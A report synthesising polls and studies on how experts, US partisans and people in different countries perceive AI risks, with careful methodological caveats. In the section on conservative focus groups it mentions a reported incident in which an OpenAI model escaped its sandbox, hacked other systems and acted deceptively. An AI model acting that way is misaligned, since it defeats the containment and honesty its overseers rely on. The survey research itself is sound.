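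Comparing students at one university removes some of the differences between experts and voters. For the *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI*, Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues (2024) invited all Harvard undergraduates in April 2024 and kept the 273 responses that passed a reading check. About 40% of the students agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The 98 who had taken a computer science class on AI were significantly more likely to agree than the 175 who hadn't. They were also more likely to expect AI to surpass humans at almost everything within 30 years.

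The comparison of experts and voters would suggest the opposite. But students who already think AI will transform the world have more reason to take a class on it, so the class may not have changed anyone's mind. Two of the paper's four authors also belonged to a student group devoted to AI safety, which could have attracted like-minded respondents. Students can also consider extinction a priority without expecting it. When Hirabayashi and colleagues asked students to describe their biggest concerns in their own words, 44 of the 134 answers were about job loss and nine were about extinction.

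AI researchers' fears also differ according to what they expect AI to become. In the 2024 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues of people who had worked on AI papers, 51% agreed and 24% disagreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI with broadly human-level abilities, was inevitable. About 5% of those who thought it inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. The doubters were more worried about hype (10% against 2%).

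Where the researchers worked mattered less. Those in companies named jobs slightly more often than those in universities (9% against 7%), but the same share of each group named existential risk.

Familiarity with AI safety research, which studies how to keep advanced systems under control, may matter more than skill in machine learning. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they fell into two groups, those who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who expected it to become an agent that people might not be able to control. The term "scalable oversight" refers to methods for supervising AI systems that surpass humans. Of the experts who knew the term well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. The most concerned experts knew slightly less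 than the others about standard machine-learning methods.

Field suggests that some people are sceptical about catastrophic risk because they don't know the safety literature. But it is just as likely that worry leads people to the literature, since those who already fear losing control of AI have more reason to read about preventing it. Field also recruited most of the roughly ten safety researchers in the sample from a single fellowship. They knew the safety terms and were far more worried than the other participants, so they could account for much of the link between knowledge and worry. When Field gave participants short readings about AI's dangers, their opinions hardly changed.

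A Harvard audience changed its opinion more after hearing the arguments in person. At a public event in March 2026, Soares, who runs an institute that warns of extinction by AI, gave a talk based on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Kestin questioned him about it. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, those who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate of the risk by an average of 12 points. The ten self-described experts lowered theirs by an average of four points, but only two of them changed their answer.

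But Kestin and Soares found no significant link between how much people had already heard about the arguments and their initial estimate of the risk. The audience had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, and its average initial estimate was about 50%. People new to the arguments who were less worried may have stayed at home.

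## How does politics change the danger people expect?

American liberals are now more likely than conservatives to worry that AI will end humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly moved, from 45% to 44%.

WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reported a similar near-tie in August 2023, when 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans told YouGov they believed AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race.

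YouGov compared whoever called themselves liberal in each year, so people changing their label rather than their opinion could explain some of the change since 2023, but not much of it. If the share who were worried had stayed at 42% among people who were already liberal in 2023, newcomers would have to make up about a third of liberals in 2026, and all of them would have to be worried. Age doesn't explain the change well either, because young Americans already leaned liberal and feared extinction more in 2023, when liberals as a group were no more worried than conservatives.

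### How far apart are the parties?

The gap between Democrats and Republicans depends on how worried people must be to be counted. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks "very serious" in a poll for *The Economist* on 18–21 September 2026. Yet the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found almost no difference between the parties in the share who considered AI at least somewhat risky for society, and described AI as a relatively nonpartisan issue.

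Three other surveys fall between these two or close to one of them. Pew Research Center asked in June 2025 whether people felt more concerned or excited about AI in daily life, and *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) gives the results by party. YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) covers the effects AI has already had on society. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked employed people whether they worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI.

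| View | Date | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Democrats minus Republicans (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is at least somewhat risky for society | 2026 | 85% | 87% | 84% | 1 |
| More concerned than excited about AI | June 2025 | 51% | – | 50% | 1 |
| AI has had a negative effect on society | Feb–Mar 2026 | 48% | 43% | 39% | 9 |
| Worried about losing own job or hours to AI | Feb–Mar 2026 | 50% | 41% | 32% | 18 |
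| AI's risks are very serious | September 2026 | 53% | 45% | 29% | 24 |

Pew counted independents who lean towards a party as members of it, which is why that row has no separate figure for them.

"At least somewhat risky" covers both mild unease and terror, so the parties can agree on it while disagreeing about how bad the risk is. The top and bottom rows, taken at face value, suggest that about 62% of the Democrats who see a risk call it very serious, compared with about 34% of the Republicans who do. The comparison is rough because the two surveys questioned different people, and the gap could have grown over the summer.

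Democrats and Republicans judge technology as a whole about equally harshly. In YouGov's February–March survey of 2,177 adult citizens, 23% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans thought technology had been bad for society. Republicans were more negative than Democrats about television (18% against 10%) and smartphones (22% against 17%), while Democrats were more negative about AI.

Democrats and Republicans still agree on some questions. In October 2026, 64% of Americans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes this concern as bipartisan. About eight in ten adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers. Clearer Thinking's October 2025 study likewise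 found that politics had no notable effect on overall concern.

### People using AI, or AI acting alone?

Liberals who fear that AI will end humanity may be picturing a machine that escapes its makers, or a government that uses AI to start a war. In the September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% of Americans said they were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% said they were more concerned about autonomous AI agents.

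Most people who worry about human survival don't put loss of control first. Even if everyone who chose autonomous agents was among the 73% concerned about survival, they would make up only 45% of that group. If the 14% who chose neither danger were all in it too, that would still leave at least a quarter of all Americans who worry about survival but are more afraid of people using AI than of AI agents. They may also fear the agents, since Quinnipiac asked only which danger concerned them more.

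Similarly, YouGov's 61% figure for liberals shows that they are more concerned about one outcome, but not how they expect it to happen.

National totals can't show whether answers differed by party, gender or age. Even if Democrats and Republicans had both split 52 to 33, they could have had different culprits in mind. Both might say they feared misuse, with a Democrat thinking of the American military and a Republican of the Chinese one. Other surveys give this guess some support, because they show that the parties differ widely in whom they trust with technology.

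Jain's poll for the magazine *The Argument*, which ran from 29 May to 3 June 2026, measured whether people expected extinction by AI rather than how much it concerned them. It found that 27% of registered voters thought extinction likely, but 25% of all voters thought so and still left AI out of their top two political issues. Only about 2% of all voters both expected extinction and ranked AI that highly.

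Jain also writes that many voters believe AI could cause mass unemployment, but most opposed banning automation except in software engineering and manufacturing, the two industries already most exposed to AI. Jain thinks opinion could shift quickly once people see harm in their own lives, and compares AI to abortion. Polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but how much it would hurt Republicans became clear only after it happened. If Jain is right, the present gap between the parties may not last, because people can easily change their minds about something they don't care much about.

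### Inequality on the left, moral values on the right

One popular account is that the right fears AI as a tool of cultural control, while the left fears inequality and corporate power. YouGov's technology survey is only a partial test of this, because YouGov asked how concerned people were about the effects of technology in general, not just AI. Someone worried about the environment may have been thinking of data centres or cars.

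| Concerned about technology's effect on | All adults | Democrats | Republicans | Democrats minus Republicans (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 58% | 75% | 39% | 36 |
| Economic inequality | 57% | 70% | 44% | 26 |
| Discrimination | 57% | 70% | 44% | 26 |
| Moral values | 69% | 63% | 75% | -12 |
| Survival of the human race | 41% | 46% | 37% | 9 |

Democrats were more worried overall, but extinction made up about the same share of each party's total in the table, at 14% for Democrats and 15% for Republicans. The share for moral values differed far more, at 19% of the Democratic total and 31% of the Republican total. These shares cover only the five dangers listed, which YouGov singled out because the parties disagreed about them.

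Large majorities of Americans worried about technology's effects on misinformation (84%), personal privacy (83%) and government surveillance (76%). YouGov doesn't mention a party difference on any of the three in its account of the survey. Such widespread concern leaves less room for a party gap as wide as the one over inequality.

Still, Democrats and Republicans may fear surveillance by different institutions. The next table shows how many people in each party at least somewhat trusted each institution to use technology responsibly.

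| Institution | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| The military | 47% | 77% |
| Law enforcement agencies | 45% | 71% |
| The US government | 29% | 50% |
| Schools | 77% | 59% |
| News organisations | 64% | 36% |

Democrats trust the institutions that could watch and punish people less than Republicans do, while Republicans have less trust in the ones that shape what people believe. So a Democrat who worries about surveillance plausibly pictures the police, and a Republican who worries about misinformation plausibly pictures a newsroom. But YouGov didn't ask respondents what they pictured, and people can trust an institution less than the other party does without expecting a catastrophe from it.

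The 26-point gap strongly supports the claim about inequality. The claim is less certain for corporate power, which concerned 70% of adults in the same survey, compared with 57% for inequality. Republicans made up about a third of the sample. If only 44% of them were concerned about corporate power, the same share as for inequality, about 83% of everyone else would have to be concerned for the total to reach 70%. That is possible, but it seems more likely that many Republicans share this fear. Quinnipiac's finding that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies also suggests that distrust crosses party lines.

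The evidence about the right is weaker. Fear of cultural control means expecting somebody to use AI to impose values on others. The closest item on YouGov's list is "moral values", but a parent who worries about pornography or rudeness online would choose it too. Concern about free speech (64% of adults) might be a better measure, but YouGov reports no party gap on it.

Worry about job loss doesn't clearly divide by party. In Annenberg's survey, employed Democrats were 18 points more likely than employed Republicans to worry about their own work, but answers to most questions in Anthropic's much larger survey differed little by party. Annenberg's gap may partly reflect differences in the jobs Democrats and Republicans hold. Americans with degrees lean Democratic, and in Anthropic's survey fear of job loss rose with education. Republicans may also have worried less because they expected the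 economy to do well under a Republican president.

### Which warnings persuade conservatives?

Conservatives can come to see an AI catastrophe as plausible, but warnings from AI executives don't seem to persuade them. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in late July and August. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to a message to show their response to each part. Engagious ran separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

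In the July round, participants heard that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the August round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of a real incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox (a closed testing environment), hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

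| Message | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| AI executives warn of catastrophe | Fairly convincing | Not convincing |
| An AI model escaped its test environment | Persuasive | Persuasive |
| AI is making people dumber | Weak | Weak |
| AI is dehumanising | Much stronger than "dumber" | Stronger than "dumber", but a little less so |
| China could get control of chips and use them against the US | Less concerned | More concerned |

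The incident is an example of loss of control, so conservatives don't appear to reject that pathway itself. They may have wanted evidence from someone other than the people selling the technology, since an executive who warns that a product could end the world also implies that it is powerful.

The "dumber" message failed because people who used AI didn't think it was making them dumber, though they did worry about children. Similarly, Anthropic found that most people who fear cognitive dependency don't expect to suffer much if they lose access to AI. The "dehumanising" message worked slightly better with liberals, which doesn't fit well with the idea that cultural fears about AI are right-wing.

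Conservatives who worried about China feared that a rival state would misuse AI, and this fear also affected the policies they wanted. Some conservative men objected that limits on American companies wouldn't bind Chinese ones, but most of these men supported a binding international agreement. Conservatives generally preferred specific rules to "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. Liberals accepted the rules too, but some expected companies to ignore them or the government to enforce them badly.

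These results are weaker evidence than a survey. Focus groups are too small to give percentages for the public, and Engagious was looking for messages that would build support for safety rules. It also changed more than one thing between rounds. The August script acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction and used the dehumanisation argument, so the incident may not be the only cause of the different results. A randomised experiment could settle this by giving liberals and conservatives scripts that differ only in whether they include the incident.

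### Does it matter which party holds the presidency?

People may feel safer about a dangerous technology when their own side is in charge of it. The timing of several changes fits this explanation, since a Democrat was president in 2023 and a Republican in 2026.

From 2021, when Joe Biden took office, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to tell Pew they felt more concerned than excited about AI. By June 2025, five months after Donald Trump returned to the White House, the two parties were equally likely to say so. Pew's national figures had hardly changed since 2024, so Republicans had probably become less worried while Democrats became more worried.

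Trust in government changed too. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that by February 2026 Democrats had less confidence than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. One would expect this if people judge regulators by who appoints them.

YouGov's trend on extinction could also reflect the change of president, even though conservatives stayed about as worried as before, because concern may have risen generally over the same period. Suppose events since 2023 had raised everyone's worry by nine points, while the new president added ten points among liberals and removed ten among conservatives. Liberals would have gone from 42% to 61% and conservatives from 45% to 44%, as YouGov found. This doesn't prove that both changes happened, only that they could have cancelled out among conservatives.

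Independents are harder to explain. They have no party that won or lost the presidency, yet in September they were closer to Democrats than to Republicans in calling AI's risks very serious. In an April 2026 Fox News poll, 64% of independents and 61% of Democrats had an unfavourable view of AI, and both were among the groups most pessimistic about it. Perhaps most of the country has grown more worried, while Republicans have a reason not to. Trump opposes slowing AI down, arguing that China would gain an advantage, and Republicans who trust him may have adopted his view. Most people evidently don't share it, since 67% of adults in the AP-NORC poll disapproved of his handling of AI.

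Republicans may be following Trump's opinion of AI, which is a slightly different explanation from party control of the government. If so, a Republican president who warned about the technology could make them more worried. Not all Republican politicians have taken Trump's side. Tech Brew (2025) describes a growing split between the party's populists and its allies in Silicon Valley. In the summer of 2025, 99 senators voted down a moratorium that would have limited states' power to regulate AI. Republican voters therefore hear both views from their own party.

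Voters don't yet associate AI strongly with either party. In a Fox News poll, 51% said the Democrats would handle it better and 46% said the Republicans would, a difference within the margin of error. Thirteen per cent of Republicans chose the Democrats.

The executives' warnings in September 2026 may have widened the gap, since Engagious had found that liberals took such warnings more seriously. But the warnings can't have created it, because in February and March Democrats were already nine points more likely than Republicans both to worry that a technology would end the human race and to think AI had harmed society.

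Differences in AI use probably explain little of the 17-point gap in worry about extinction between liberals and conservatives in September. YouGov (2026) reported in March that people who call themselves very liberal are more likely than the very conservative to have tried AI (71% against 61%) but less likely to use it regularly (18% against 28%). Even if regular users were 30 points less worried about extinction than everyone else, that ten-point difference in regular use would produce a gap of only three points. The 30-point assumption also probably overstates the effect of use, because frequent users in YouGov's 2023 poll were more worried about extinction than people who never used AI.

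Pollsters will get a better test when the presidency next changes parties. If a Democrat takes office and liberals become calmer while conservatives become more alarmed, party control will seem to explain much of the change in opinion. If liberals stay at around 60%, something else must have changed their minds.

### Evidence from other countries

Evidence on politics and AI fears outside the United States is thin. In Britain, YouGov recorded rising concern in September 2026, but a national rise doesn't show which voters became more worried. Elsey and Moss's survey from the summer of 2024 remains the most relevant evidence on extinction. Reform UK voters tended to name AI most often as a likely cause of extinction, nearly the opposite of the American pattern two years later. But that estimate was imprecise and may partly reflect how few of them named climate change.

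That result is hard to use as a test of the effect of party control because Elsey and Moss questioned people less than a month after Labour replaced the Conservatives in government. Reform was in opposition both before and after the election, while the Conservatives had only just lost power.

The studies of surveillance and facial recognition compare Germans with people in other countries, but they don't compare supporters of different German parties. So Germans' unusual dislike of being watched could be more common on the left, more common on the right or equally common on both sides.

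Who is in government may affect people's fears in Latin America too. Cremaschi and colleagues interpret their results as showing that the left was more afraid than the right of losing work to robots, but that this gap shrank over time. In the same period, Brazil, Colombia and Mexico all replaced centrist or right-wing presidents with left-wing ones. The researchers didn't test whether this caused the change, and the signs in their paper are inconsistent, so it is uncertain even which side was more afraid.

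## Are the national differences real, and what could explain them?

Fear of AI differs between countries by more than chance could produce. In *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, Dong, Conway and colleagues asked 500 people in each of 20 countries how afraid they were, from 0 to 100, of AI working as a doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker or journalist. They then created 20 imaginary countries, each made up of 500 answers drawn at random from the whole pool. The imaginary countries' averages were typically one or two points from the overall mean, while the real countries' averages were typically four to six points from it. Fear was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China.

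Fear of an AI judge is very different from fear of a catastrophe, though. Even when a gap between countries isn't due to chance, a poor translation or an unusual group of respondents could explain it.

### How big a gap has to be

If opinion in two countries is identical and close to 50%, polls that ask n people in each country the same yes-or-no question will differ by more than 1.96 × √(0.5/n) only about one time in 20.

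| People in each sample | Gap that chance rarely exceeds |
|---|---|
| 250 | 8.8 points |
| 500 | 6.2 points |
| 1,000 | 4.4 points |
| 20,000 | 1.0 point |

Weighting the answers usually raises these thresholds a little. Ipsos averaged about 790 people per country in its 2025 poll on jobs, so the three-point gap between Indonesia and France could easily be due to chance, but the 28-point gap between Indonesia and Japan is too large to be explained that way. Thirty countries also make 435 pairs, and about 22 of those would look significantly different even if all 30 countries held the same opinion.

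In very large samples, even unimportant differences can be statistically significant. Anthropic interviewed well over 10,000 people in both North America and Western Europe, and the two-point gap between them in concern about jobs is too large to be chance. But it is too small to tell us much about how the two regions imagine the future, and a slight inconsistency in how Claude sorted the answers could have produced it.

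### The effect of wording

Roser (2026) compared five American surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, written for the website Our World in Data. All five used probability samples, so the differences between their results come mostly from the questions.

Pew Research Center and Gallup both offered a middle answer, and in each survey only 9% of Americans gave a positive answer. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 34% expected AI to do more good than harm and 55% expected more harm, which left 11% for any other answer. The negative share was 39% in Gallup's survey and 52% in Pew's. Within one country and a few months, the positive share therefore varied by 25 points and the negative share by 16. Many national differences are smaller than that, so it is unsafe to compare one pollster's figure for France with another's for Japan.

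All five surveys found more negative views than positive ones, however. Wording changed the size of the majority but not which side had it.

Asking the same question everywhere doesn't make countries fully comparable, because people in some countries may be more inclined to choose a middle answer. In Pew Research Center's 25-country survey, a median of 42% felt equally concerned and excited about AI, while 34% were mainly concerned and 16% mainly excited. South Koreans were the least likely to be mainly concerned, at 16%. But most South Koreans had also avoided taking a side in Kelley and colleagues' survey six years earlier, so their low level of concern may partly reflect a preference for middle answers.

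### Translation, missing opinions and rating habits

Researchers usually check a translation by having someone translate it back into the original language and comparing the two versions, as Dong and colleagues did. This catches plain errors, but two correct translations of a word can still differ in strength, as "concerned" and "worried" do in English.

The World Values Survey, a long-running international study of beliefs, shows how much results can depend on how researchers treat missing opinions. Its latest round asks whether AI is good or bad for humanity. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analysed provisional answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries, and grouped the countries by people's values and circumstances without using any answers about AI. The last two columns of the table below are approximate, and count both people who gave an opinion and people who said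 they had never heard of AI.

| Group of countries | Good, among people with an opinion | Good, including people who hadn't heard of AI | Bad, including people who hadn't heard of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious and traditional: Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia, Morocco | 66% | 54% | 28% |
| Mixed: Bolivia, Colombia, Côte d'Ivoire, Guatemala, Kenya, Malaysia, Nigeria, Pakistan, Peru, South Africa | 57% | 50% | 37% |
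| Secular: Andorra, Canada, Greece, Japan, Singapore, Slovakia, Sweden, Taiwan, Thailand, United States | 61% | 57% | 37% |

The religious countries look the most positive if people who hadn't heard of AI are left out, but the secular countries do if those people are included. The religious countries have the fewest negative answers either way. Neither comparison counts people who answered "don't know", which was a common answer in some countries. No one in Morocco or Singapore was recorded as not having heard of AI, which may be due more to the questionnaire there than to public awareness. Flanders and Nungsari also warn that nobody has tested whether the translations are equivalent.

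Rating scales also make countries harder to compare, because people in some countries may choose high numbers or agree with statements more readily than people elsewhere. The many Indonesians who told Ipsos that AI was likely both to destroy and to create jobs may simply tend to answer "likely".

One remedy is to compare how people rank dangers, since even someone who rates everything highly has to rate some things above others. In all 20 countries that Dong and colleagues studied, AI judges were the most or second most feared of the six occupations. AI journalists were the least or second least feared in 17. This suggests that countries differ more in how much people fear AI than in what they fear most. But the six occupations don't correspond to the pathways, so countries could still differ in whether people expect surveillance or loss of control.

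An AI system that sorts answers in dozens of languages could create false differences between countries if it is more accurate in some languages than in others. If 10% of people in each of two regions mentioned surveillance, and the system detected nine in ten mentions in one region's language but seven in ten in the other's, the published shares would be 9% and 7%. An error of that size could explain the small gap in mentions of cognitive atrophy between East Asia and the rest of Anthropic's interviewees. Such errors seem unlikely to explain the whole gap in mentions of surveillance between Western Europe (17%) and East Asia (7%), because Claude would have had to miss about six in ten East Asian mentions while catching every Western European one.

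### Who answers in poorer countries

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) may have reached people in poorer countries who were not typical of the population. The team, led from the University of Melbourne, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries, recruited through online panels in late 2024 and early 2025. In emerging economies, 80% of respondents used AI regularly and on purpose, compared with 58% in advanced ones.

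A few months later, Pew Research Center interviewed people in India and Kenya face to face. Only 14% of Indians and 12% of Kenyans had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with about half of people in Japan, Germany, France and the United States. People can use AI without having heard a lot about it, but Pew's results are hard to reconcile with the online surveys unless enthusiasts were much more common in the online panels than in the wider population.

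The differences between emerging and advanced economies in Gillespie and colleagues' survey remained after the researchers controlled for age and education. This rules out the explanation that panels in poorer countries are optimistic simply because they contain too many young graduates. But a 30-year-old graduate in Lagos who joins an online panel may still be keener on technology than one who doesn't, and controlling for age and education doesn't correct for that.

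Pew interviewed people by telephone in countries such as Germany, Japan and Canada, but face to face in every middle-income country it covered. People may be more polite about a new technology when an interviewer is in their home, so the interview method could explain some of the difference between richer and poorer countries.

Opt-in panels can also give badly wrong results in rich countries. Roser left them out of his comparison. In an extreme example he gives, 20% of Americans under 30 in an opt-in poll agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked its randomly recruited panel the same question, 3% agreed.

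The questions come mostly from rich countries. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 works on public attitudes and found that 28.3% covered the United States and 10.4% compared several countries. A list of dangers written for Americans will probably miss some that matter elsewhere. Mongolian students, for example, were concerned about incomplete answers in their own language, a problem an American pollster has little reason to list.

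### What each explanation predicts

The broad contrasts hold up better under these checks than the exact rankings. North Americans seem more worried than East Asians in several surveys with different methods. In the World Risk Poll of 2019, which Dong and colleagues cite, 47% of North Americans and 11% of East Asians worried about harm from AI. GlobeScan found a similar contrast among young people in 2026.

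India shows why the rankings are less reliable. Indians were among the most fearful in Dong and colleagues' survey and in GlobeScan's, but only 19% told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI. Someone who sees great danger in AI but even greater benefits could report fear in the first two surveys without telling Pew they were more concerned than excited.

Researchers have mostly tried to explain how much people fear or accept AI in general, not which disaster they expect, so the predictions about pathways in the table are largely inferences from each explanation.

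| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Jobs exposed to AI | More fear of job loss where many people do office or software work |
| Income and growth | Similar fears everywhere, but more hope where people expect to become better off |
| Trust in government | More fear of surveillance and loss of control where few people trust the state |
| Media coverage | More fear of whichever danger the national news reports most |
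| Stories about machines | More fear of loss of control where fiction is full of rebellious robots |
| Individualism | More fear of surveillance and of losing personal control in individualist cultures |

### Jobs and income

Exposure to AI helps explain which workers feel threatened, but it is a poor explanation of which countries expect job losses. Rich countries have more office work that AI could do, yet in the Ipsos poll Indonesians were as likely as Singaporeans to expect many job losses, and the Japanese were the least likely of all. A proper test would compare each country's mix of occupations with its answers about work. Dong and colleagues came closest, with an index of each country's investment in AI and use of it. The index had no significant correlation with fear of AI in any of the six occupations.

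National income seems to affect hope about AI more than fear of it, since people in richer and poorer countries see similar risks. In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, 57% of people in emerging economies trusted AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced economies. Half of people in emerging economies thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 38% in advanced ones. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people in emerging economies have more to gain from AI, including a faster route to prosperity.

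Attitudes to AI don't always follow national income. People in Norway, Switzerland, Singapore, Israel and Latvia were comparatively positive about AI, although these countries count as advanced economies. In the World Values Survey, the mixed group, which includes Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan, was less positive than the secular group, which is mostly rich countries. Dong and colleagues found no significant correlation between a country's gross domestic product and how much its people fear AI.

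Dong and colleagues could have missed a moderate link with income, because with only 20 countries a correlation has to exceed about 0.44 to be statistically significant. None of these studies separates how rich a country is from how fast its economy is growing, although someone whose income has doubled in 15 years may well see new technology differently from someone whose income is higher but has stagnated.

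### Trust in government

People who are enthusiastic about AI are generally more likely to trust their own country to regulate it, according to Pew Research Center. The extremes among Pew's 25 countries fit this pattern. In India, 89% trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, and few were mainly concerned about AI. In Greece, 22% trusted their country to do so, and about half were mainly concerned. Among Americans, 44% trusted their country and 47% did not.

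Trust might make people less afraid, but people who like AI may also see less need for strict rules and be easier to satisfy. Pew found that in many countries trust depends on whether people support the governing parties, so trust partly reflects how they feel about the current government.

Trust doesn't seem to make people less likely to expect job losses. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) is among the works that argue it should, citing research from Southern Europe and Latin America in which fear of losing jobs to AI was especially strong where trust was low. But 74% of Indonesians told Pew they trusted their country to regulate AI, and Indonesians were also among the most likely to tell Ipsos that many jobs would disappear. People can trust a government to write sensible rules and still doubt that it can save their jobs.

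Surveillance should be a better test of the theory, since the state may be doing the watching. The German results are a problem for it. Germans and the Dutch trust the European Union to regulate AI more than people in the other member states Pew surveyed do, yet Germans are unusually wary of facial recognition. Perhaps they trust the EU because they expect it to restrain the companies and governments that worry them. AEI's *WEIRD Institutions and Consumers' Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in 31 Countries* makes the related argument that having AI rules at all may change how people in Western democracies see the technology.

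*Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) found that people in more democratic countries accepted AI less and considered it less trustworthy. The paper combined Gillespie and colleagues' averages for 47 countries with a 0-to-10 democracy index. After adjusting for income, age, education and knowledge of AI, it found that ratings were roughly 0.2 to 0.3 points lower on a seven-point scale in countries that scored five points higher on the index. Accounting for democracy also reduced the gap in attitudes between emerging and advanced economies by 35% to 40%.

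Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people who are used to opaque decisions from officials may object less to opaque decisions from machines. The result held when they used democracy scores from 2017, before the AI boom, and when they left out China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt. But people under authoritarian rule may also hide their doubts about a technology their government promotes.

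Democracy alone explained 49% of the variation in acceptance between countries, and adding respondents' self-rated knowledge of AI raised this to 88%. Part of that increase could come from rating habits, because people who tend to choose high numbers will report both more knowledge and more acceptance.

None of this tests the prediction about pathways. A country's public could accept AI because few people fear surveillance, or because many fear it but want the benefits anyway.

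### Does geography matter more than ideology?

The polling firm Mandate asked nearly 14,000 people in nine countries about AI. According to an article in Social Europe, 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI was already having negative effects on society, compared with 35% of people in the seven continental European countries. The national samples averaged about 1,550 people, so the four-point gap between Americans and Britons barely exceeds what chance could produce, while the 15-point gap between Americans and continental Europeans far exceeds it.

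Social Europe concludes that country matters more than ideology in shaping views of AI. Among progressive voters in the United States and Britain, up to 57% called AI harmful, while similar voters in Hungary, Poland and Spain mostly gave positive or neutral answers. This is good evidence that being on the left doesn't make people hostile to AI everywhere.

It doesn't show that ideology matters much less within the United States. If the 57% refers to American progressives, and they make up between a third and a half of the country's voters, then about 43% to 47% of other Americans would have to call AI harmful for the total to reach 50%. The political gap would then be 10 to 14 points, almost as wide as the 15-point gap between Americans and continental Europeans. American Democrats and Republicans were 24 points apart in September 2026 on whether AI's risks are "very serious".

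Continental Europeans are also less decided. Between 41% and 45% of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary gave a neutral answer or said they didn't know, so they could still move towards the American view.

Social Europe offers several reasons for the difference. About 63% of Americans said a data centre next door would be bad news, while the share in European countries was a third to a half as large. Social Europe also argues that the job losses blamed on AI haven't yet begun in continental Europe. People in the two English-speaking countries also use AI less, with 37% of Britons and 47% of Americans using a chatbot every week, compared with 65% of Spaniards. Low use could cause scepticism or result from it.

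These reasons concern the environment and work, and none of them predicts more fear of extinction. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* provides a rough check. People in the English-speaking countries were more negative about AI in general, but in all nine countries polled, only 9% to 16% of people chose robots or AI as one of three likely causes of human extinction, compared with 53% to 65% who chose nuclear war.

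### News and stories

News coverage can change what people believe about AI, at least briefly. In Hoes and Gilardi's study, five headlines slightly raised belief in existential threats. National coverage also varies. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which three decades of *New York Times* articles were more often positive about AI than negative. It also cites a study in which headlines in European and American newspapers became more negative after ChatGPT launched.

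To test the media explanation, researchers would need to count how often each country's news mentions job losses, surveillance or runaway AI, then see whether people there name the same dangers. The studies that Brauner and colleagues cite describe the coverage without making that comparison. The amount of news alone doesn't seem to explain the national differences. About half of adults in both Japan and the United States have heard a lot about AI, but young Americans were more than three times as likely as young Japanese people to call its dangers very serious.

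The stories people grew up with may explain national differences better than the news does. *Imagining AI* (2023), edited by Cave and Dihal, collects essays on how different cultures have portrayed intelligent machines. A common version of the argument contrasts the killer robots in American films with the friendlier robots in Japanese ones. *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence* (Rice and Wu, 2025) adds a religious explanation. Shinto, a Japanese religion, draws a less sharp line between humans and other things, which may make robots seem less alien.

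This explanation predicts that a tradition of rebellious machines should increase fear of losing control but not fear of unemployment. Brauner and colleagues' comparison of Germans and Chinese people fits this prediction, since the Germans saw far more risk in AI that humans can't control. But the study was small and didn't ask participants about films. Turkey is also hard to explain this way, because Turks were among the least fearful people in Dong and colleagues' survey, alongside the Japanese and the Chinese, but don't share Japan's religious tradition. The story of machines turning on their makers had also spread well beyond the countries that made it famous, reaching Brazil by 2019.

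### National culture or individual people?

Psychologists often compare cultures by whether people think of themselves more as individuals or as members of a group. Esade's *How reactions to AI are shaped by cultural differences* reports that individualists are more likely to see AI as an invasion of privacy and a threat to their autonomy. That would explain why Western Europeans mention surveillance more than East Asians do. Similarly, Dong and colleagues cite a finding that Chinese people care less than European Americans about controlling AI and more about feeling connected to it.

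Tests across many countries have found little evidence that individualism explains the national differences. Dong and colleagues found no significant correlation between individualism and fear of AI in any occupation, and Kiss and Rosa-García found little sign that it accounted for the link between democracy and attitudes. Individualism also doesn't easily explain why Germans are warier than Americans of facial recognition in private hands, since Americans usually score as more individualist.

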